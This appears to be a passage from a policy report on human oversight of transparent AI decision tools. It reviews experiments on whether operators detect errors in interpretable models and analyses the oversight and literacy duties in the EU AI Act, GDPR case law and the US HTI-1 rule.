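In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) gave people a transparent model, ample time, and help in understanding it, whereas people in the meal experiment saw an AI's advice but had no means of studying the model behind it. The transparent model, an explainable boosting machine, predicted how many bikes people would rent in a given hour from the weather, the season, the time and the type of day. The researchers deliberately trained it on too little data, which raised its average error from about 80 rentals to about 130 and made some of its curves implausible, including one that showed demand rising in high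 winds.

The 42 participants all had at least a year of work experience and made decisions in fields such as marketing or operations. They spent an average of 74 minutes on the study and could earn a bonus for accurate predictions. It had four stages:

1. They completed a tutorial on reading the curves. The researchers told them the size of the model's average error and said that the bike company had had trouble with inaccurate predictions.
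2. They predicted rentals for 16 practice cases while looking at the model's prediction and curves, and learned the true number after each one. The researchers had chosen eight cases that the model predicted well and eight that it predicted badly.
3. They made predictions for new but similar cases, without feedback.
4. They answered eight questions about how the model behaved and eight about where it was most wrong.

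During the practice cases, participants could also get help reading the curves. They were randomly assigned either a page of written questions and answers or a chat assistant that used a large language model and could query the bike model. Neither was available afterwards.

| Measure | All participants | Comparison | Chat assistant | Written guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in rentals | 99 | 121 for the model on its own | 101 | 98 |
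| Questions about the model's behaviour answered correctly | 48% | 20% by guessing | 50% | 47% |
| Weak regions identified | 33% | 17% by guessing | 34% | 31% |

People beat the model, which participants in the apartment experiments had not managed on ordinary apartments. When asked to find its weak regions, they gave roughly 2.6 correct answers out of eight, about twice the 1.3 expected by chance. This is still a low score for people who had studied the curves, had seen eight bad predictions and knew that the model was faulty.

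Everyone in the study had the predictions, the curves, the feedback and some form of help, so the study can't show which of these made a difference, or whether any did. Participants knew from everyday life that few people cycle in a storm, so they might have done as well without the curves. The feedback alone might have taught them to adjust certain predictions up or down.

People can also predict more accurately than a model without noticing any particular flaw in it. Suppose 400 people rent a bike, the model predicts 500, and a participant who would have guessed 260 settles on 380 as a compromise. Her own guess was worse than the model's, but her final prediction is off by only 20 because her guess was too low and the model's was too high. Participants' answers to the questions about weak regions are therefore better evidence that they detected errors than their predictions are.

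None of the differences between the chat assistant and the written guidance was statistically significant. Kruschel and colleagues say they would not expect a much larger sample to change this, but their published test result implies that the assistant could have reduced the average error by as much as 10 rentals or increased it by as much as 15. Participants also made little use of the help, and the curves may already have shown them what they needed. This study gives an office no reason to prefer a chat assistant to a page of written answers, which is easier to check for mistakes.

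Kruschel and colleagues present these results as preliminary. They plan a full study that varies the curves, the help and the feedback separately, and includes groups without help and with a black-box model. They also plan to use a more realistic error rate, since a model that fails in half of the practice cases may make people unusually suspicious.

### A different model for each user

If one set of curves doesn't suit everybody, designers could change the model itself. Many models often predict about equally well from the same data, which researchers call the Rashomon effect. Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (*Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, 2025) used this to tailor additive models to individual people. They prepared 92 versions of a bike-rental model with similar accuracy. Some versions left out an input such as wind speed, some had smoother curves, and some had more heatmaps for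 pairs of inputs.

The 108 participants, who all had management experience, looked at different versions and rated how helpful each was. For 53 of them, a program used the ratings to choose which version to show next and which to assign at the end. The other 55 got a version at random. Everyone then wrote five insights that a manager of a bike company could use.

The 53 people ended up with 44 different versions, which the researchers take as a sign that people's needs differ. The number alone is weak evidence, because 53 random draws from 92 versions would produce about 40 different ones. The researchers also report that each person rated the models' features consistently, but that people disagreed with one another.

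The quality of the insights did not differ significantly between versions. People with a personalised model averaged 1.82 points out of 6 per insight, and those with a random one averaged 1.88. Ratings of usefulness, ease of use and mental effort did not differ significantly either. Most insights only described the curves, so the task may not have shown how well people understood them. The researchers did not test whether anyone could find an error.

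Personalised models could also make a claimant's score depend on which caseworker opened the file, because two versions with the same overall accuracy can give different results for the same person. An office can avoid this by keeping one model and changing only how it presents the result to each caseworker.

### A sample operator sheet

The table below shows an example of a half-page sheet for someone who uses the two-input apartment model at work. The right-hand column gives the evidence for each line, but nobody has tested the sheet as a whole.

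| Line on the sheet | Evidence |
|---|---|
| **First:** Before you look at the price, write down what you think the apartment will sell for. | Some. Visible weights did no harm when people priced apartments first. Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing designs reduced overreliance, but not that this one works best. |
| **What it uses:** The number of bathrooms and the square footage, and nothing else. | Some, for leaving out the weights. In three of the four apartment experiments, people who saw them corrected the price of the three-bathroom apartment less. |
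| **What it ignores:** Bedrooms, total rooms, the maintenance fee, days on the market, and distance to the subway and to a school. | Untested. |
| **Usual error:** Half of its prices are within $____ of the sale price, based on ____ recent sales. | Untested as a help in finding errors. The owner of the model has to calculate the figure from sales that the designers did not use to build the formula. |
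| **Cases to distrust:** Apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The price is probably too high. | Some. The formula overpriced one real apartment of this kind by $541,000, and a red message moved people away from such prices. In Cabrera and colleagues, notes on weak cases helped in one group out of six. |
| **What to do then:** Enter the apartment again with no more bathrooms than bedrooms. Compare the new price with recent sales of similar apartments. | Untested. For the one real apartment, the new price would be $191,000 too high instead of $541,000. |
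| **Other errors:** The price can also be far off for an apartment that looks ordinary. | The error is real, since one such apartment sold for $560,000 more than the formula gives. Whether this line makes people more careful is untested. |

If the display of a transparent model leaves out the formula, an auditor or a dissatisfied seller should still be able to read it elsewhere.

The line about bathrooms would probably work better on the screen than on paper, because software can compare two numbers and show the warning only when it applies. The benefits office could do the same for shared houses only if it recorded who lives in one. Otherwise, the caseworker has to ask, so the sheet should include the question.

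Researchers could test the sheet by randomly giving some operators the paper version, some the on-screen warning and some neither. The test should include a few apartments that have more bathrooms than bedrooms but that the formula prices correctly, such as a luxury flat whose buyers do pay for a second bathroom. Otherwise an operator who lowered every such price would score as well as one who could tell which prices were wrong.

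## What law and official guidance require for operators

No law requires employers to give staff a half-page sheet like the one for apartment prices, though European and American rules require parts of it. The officials who wrote those rules had to decide what makes an operator competent, and the experiments support some of their assumptions better than others.

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) divides duties between providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, the organisations that use it. Most of the duties that concern operators apply only to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits, and Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July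 2026.

### Whether a points score counts as AI

The Act may not cover the simplest transparent models. Its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. Civil servants wrote most of the Polish questionnaire, so a similar tool might fall outside the Act even if it determined what help people could get. A score whose weights a program computed from past cases is more likely to count as an AI system, but the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines also place some uses of linear and logistic regression outside that definition.

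A tool isn't exempt from the Act just because it is simple. The Omnibus added a list of the kinds of AI system that official assessors may be authorised to inspect, and the list includes expert systems and systems that process structured data. The amended Act also has a rule for high-risk systems built without training a model on data.

Because the boundary is uncertain, an agency that chooses a simple score so that people can understand it might have no duty under the Act to give its staff instructions, training or authority.

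### Article 13: instructions that the deployer can understand

Providers of high-risk systems must supply instructions for use. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 13*, these cover the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations and risks, and the arrangements for human oversight. An operator could not learn all of this from a published table of points.

However, the provider has some choice over which measure of accuracy to report. Article 13 does not expressly require the provider of the invented fraud score to disclose that most flagged claims are honest, so the provider could leave this out and report that the score classifies about 90 percent of claims correctly.

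The Act also leaves room for argument about who must understand the instructions. Under the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 13*, they must be "relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers", and a deployer is usually an organisation. If one statistician at the benefits office can follow the instructions but none of the caseworkers can, the provider might still argue that the deployer understands them. The preamble, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 72*, likewise refers to deployers who understand how the system works and know its strengths and limitations. It also recommends giving examples, where appropriate, of the system's limitations and of uses to avoid. Training experiments give some support to such examples.

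Article 13 doesn't require the provider to test the instructions on anyone, so a provider could write complete and accurate instructions without knowing whether an operator who read them would recognise a wrong result.

### Article 14: what overseers must be able to do

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that individual people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). It also lists five things that providers must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

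| What the overseer must be able to do | Evidence from earlier sections |
|---|---|
| Properly understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance | Mixed. People who studied the curves of a flawed bike-rental model identified a third of its weak regions, compared with 17 percent by guessing |
| Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output | Little on awareness alone. Designs that made people think first reduced overreliance, but they changed the procedure |
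| Interpret the output correctly | Often difficult. German HR managers answered only about half of the questions about a ranking correctly |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Polish counsellors could do this, but changed only 0.58 percent of profiles |
| Intervene in the system or stop it | None of these studies tested it |

Lawmakers changed the first item while negotiating the Act. The 2021 draft, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Translational model for Human Oversight measures* (2021), required overseers to "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations and to monitor it, so that they could detect signs of anomalies and address them as soon as possible. In the final text, this became "properly understand" the relevant capacities and limitations, and detecting anomalies became one of the aims of monitoring.

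The new wording is easier to satisfy and makes a weaker claim. The draft treated detection as a result of understanding and monitoring. In the apartment experiments, people who saw the two weights understood the calculation best but corrected its worst error less than others did. They had not "fully understood" the formula's limitations, but the weights on their screens did not show those limitations.

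The words "anomalies" and "malfunctions" also suit a broken machine better than a badly chosen formula. When the apartment formula gives $1,516,000 for a home with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the software has applied the formula correctly, so an overseer who watched only for software faults would find none. A regulator could still treat such a price as "unexpected performance". Barot (2024), in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, takes a broad view of the Act and writes that oversight is only a formality unless it makes it possible to detect errors and diverge from the system.

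The second item, awareness of automation bias, is harder to enforce. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) questions whether it is enough to require awareness instead of regulating the bias directly. A caseworker could correctly define automation bias for an inspector and still accept a wrong score. The paper also objects that the duty falls mainly on providers, although overreliance depends partly on where and how people use the system. A provider can put a warning about automation bias on the screen, but cannot stop an office from giving its staff only five minutes per interview.

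Article 14 specifies how many people must check an output only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a photograph. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. If each checker missed half of the false matches, and they missed them independently, both would miss only a quarter. But a man who closely resembles the suspect is likely to fool both checkers. Similarly, two caseworkers using the same table of points may overlook the same missing fact.

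For other systems, Article 14 does not set a share of errors that an overseer must catch or require a test with known errors. Technical standards might fill this gap, and Laux and Ruschemeier propose that they refer to research on how people use AI. But the standards are late, which is one reason lawmakers gave for the Omnibus.

### Article 26: competence, training and authority

Deployers of high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. This duty fits the evidence better than one based on knowledge alone, because Polish counsellors and Robodebt staff had reasons not to correct errors even when they could see them. It also covers more of the four conditions for effective oversight than a transparent model could.

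The Act does not define "competence", though its preamble mentions an adequate level of AI literacy. Professional experience may not be enough. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate.

Giving operators full power to override a score may not make decisions any fairer either. The European Commission's research centre tested 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to be fair, and others from one that was not. According to the EDPS, the professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests above fairness.

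Article 26 does not specify how an employer should assess competence or how much time an operator needs for each case. It leaves the deployer free to organise staff and resources when carrying out the oversight measures. An employer could choose overseers by asking who feels confident about AI, though confidence was a poor guide among the German HR managers.

The Commission's guidelines may provide more detail. The Omnibus now requires them to cover Article 26 too, but sets no deadline for that part. They could, for example, recommend that deployers test overseers with planted errors.

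### Article 4: AI literacy before and after the Omnibus

The duty to promote AI literacy covers all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. From February 2025, providers and deployers had to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI systems for them.

The Commission wanted to replace the AI literacy duty with encouragement. law.co.il's *EU Advances Simplification of the AI Act and the 2026 Compliance Date* (2026) reports that committees of the European Parliament insisted on keeping an obligation. Under the resulting compromise, providers and deployers have had to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" since 27 July 2026. The article adds that they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. They must still take account of people's technical knowledge, experience and training, and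 of the setting in which those people will use the system.

The independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* overstates this change when it describes it as a move from a duty of result to a duty of effort, because the words "to their best extent" already limited the old duty to what an organisation could reasonably do. But the old wording set a "sufficient" level as the goal, which gave an inspector more reason to ask whether staff had reached it than the new wording does.

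Lawmakers explained in the preamble that strict obligations did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. Operators may have lost little that would help them find wrong scores, because there is hardly any evidence that general AI literacy does. The lessons that helped in Chiang and Yin's experiment were about the particular model.

The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply, and a board of national representatives must recommend common objectives. Article 4 itself does not specify what any training must cover, how long it must last or whether it must include an exam, so an employer might satisfy it with a general talk that does not cover the score its staff use every day.

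### When the European duties apply

The Omnibus postponed Articles 13, 14 and 26 without changing their wording. The legislators delayed them because technical standards and guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities.

| Duty | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | 2 February 2025 | New wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Articles 13, 14 and 26, for the uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
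| Articles 13, 14 and 26, for AI in products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already in use on the relevant date are largely exempt until someone significantly changes their design. A bank that introduced a credit score in November 2027 could keep using it without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it made no significant design changes. Public authorities and their providers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. The exemption may matter more for transparent models than for others, since an organisation can easily keep the same table of points for many years.

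The Commission may also limit how Articles 13 and 14 apply to AI in regulated products where product law already gives equal or better protection. It has until August 2027 to specify which products and requirements this covers.

### A formula is not an explanation

European data protection law already applies to many scores, whether or not they count as AI. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to certain fully automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

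A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment had rated her as not creditworthy enough. She wanted to know why. The Court held that the company responsible for the assessment must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually used to reach its result from her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not meet this requirement.

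The Court suggested it might be enough to tell the person concerned how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests.

The ruling protects the person affected by a decision and gives operators no rights, but part of its reasoning also applies to them. The Court judged an explanation by whether the affected person could use it to exercise her rights, including the right to contest the decision, rather than by whether it was complete. By the same standard, a complete table of points is not an adequate explanation for a caseworker who can't use it to judge a claim.

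But claimants and caseworkers need different things from an explanation. If the benefits office tells a claimant that his score would have been 3 instead of 5 without the shared address, he can see at once whether the address is wrong because he knows where he lives. The caseworker does not know where he lives, and she cannot learn from the explanation how many flagged claims are honest. In the experiment with HR managers, an explanation of this kind also did not significantly improve their answers.

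The Court was also considering a complex formula. A three-factor points score might already be concise and intelligible enough to satisfy the Court, but the operator would still face all the problems in the benefits example.

The ruling may help operators more by informing the people they assess, who can then supply missing facts. A claimant who understands why the office flagged him can tell the caseworker about his divorce, which she would otherwise have to discover herself. Most of the women Eticas interviewed in Spain did not know their VioGén score, so they had no chance to point out anything it had missed.

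In an earlier ruling, from December 2023, the Court held that the German company SCHUFA was itself making an automated decision when it calculated a credit score, if lenders relied heavily on that score to decide whether to grant a loan. Barot concludes from this case that an employee who always follows the score does not provide meaningful human intervention. However, heavy reliance doesn't show that staff failed to check, because careful employees will also nearly always follow a score that is nearly always right.

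Neither ruling requires a company to show that the person understood its explanation, or a lender to show that its staff could recognise a wrong score.

### The European supervisor's two positions

The EDPS favours rule-based systems and decision trees for high-stakes decisions because people can understand them. In the same paper, it lists the belief that transparency and explanations improve oversight as an assumption that can mislead. It warns that explanations usually clarify routine decisions but may not expose a system's limits in unusual cases, when oversight matters most. It adds that a coherent explanation may even make a flawed model seem legitimate, and cites the experiment with clinicians and antidepressants as an example.

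The two positions are compatible if the warning covers only separate explanations of opaque models. An interpretable model needs no such explanation, and its rule can't misrepresent how it works. But the reason for the warning also applies to transparent models. The apartment formula shows exactly how the model prices every home, including the one with three bathrooms, without showing that that home's price is wrong.

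The positions are easier to reconcile if different people do the checking at different times. An analyst who examines the formula before anyone uses it can see that it will overvalue extra bathrooms, and can restrict its use or add a warning. This is a good reason to prefer interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. The operator who later sees one price may benefit from that warning without reading the formula. But the EDPS paper concentrates on operators who monitor a system while it is in use, and the evidence that a visible rule helps is weakest for these operators.

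Some of the EDPS's other advice depends less on the operator's understanding. It says systems should detect cases they are not equipped to handle and pass them to a person. A benefits system could do this when a claimant's declared income conflicts with official records. If staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS also advises the organisation to treat the system as if it were making the decisions on its own. The organisation would then have to consider what happens if nobody catches an error.

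The paper is explicitly guidance, not an interpretation of the law. It defines effective oversight as involvement that has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. This is closer to something an agency could measure than anything in Article 14, but it does not specify how large the effect must be or how to measure it. An agency could compare the results of the score alone with the results when an operator uses the score, as researchers have done with judges and the Public Safety Assessment.

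### The American rule on predictive tools in health records

In the United States, a health-department rule (HTI-1), published in January 2024, covers decision tools in certified health-record software. Since the start of 2025, developers that supply a predictive tool with such software have had to provide 31 pieces of information about it, called source attributes. These include the intended users and patients, uses to avoid, known limitations, the data behind the model, test results and plans for updates. The descriptions must be in plain language.

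HTI-1 is clearer than the AI Act about simple models. It treats a tool as predictive if the tool derives relationships from training data, so a short regression formula fitted to data from past patients can qualify, as can a neural network. Tools based on clinical guidelines or expert agreement have a shorter list of 13 attributes.

Much of this information resembles the Model Facts label for sepsis, and parts of it would be useful at the bedside. For example, a nurse could check whether a patient belongs to a group for which the developer advises against using the tool. But the software only has to give access to a limited set of identified users, and she may not be one of them. Even if she is, she must find the relevant line among 31 entries, which experience with model cards suggests may be difficult.

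In December 2025 the department proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove the source attribute requirement as part of a wider effort to reduce regulation. The existing rule remains in force unless the department adopts the proposal, so hospitals and developers need to check whether it has done so.

HTI-1 requires developers to disclose information, but it doesn't require anyone to check whether clinicians read it, understand it or catch more wrong predictions because of it. If the department removes the attributes, hospitals will lose a source of warnings.
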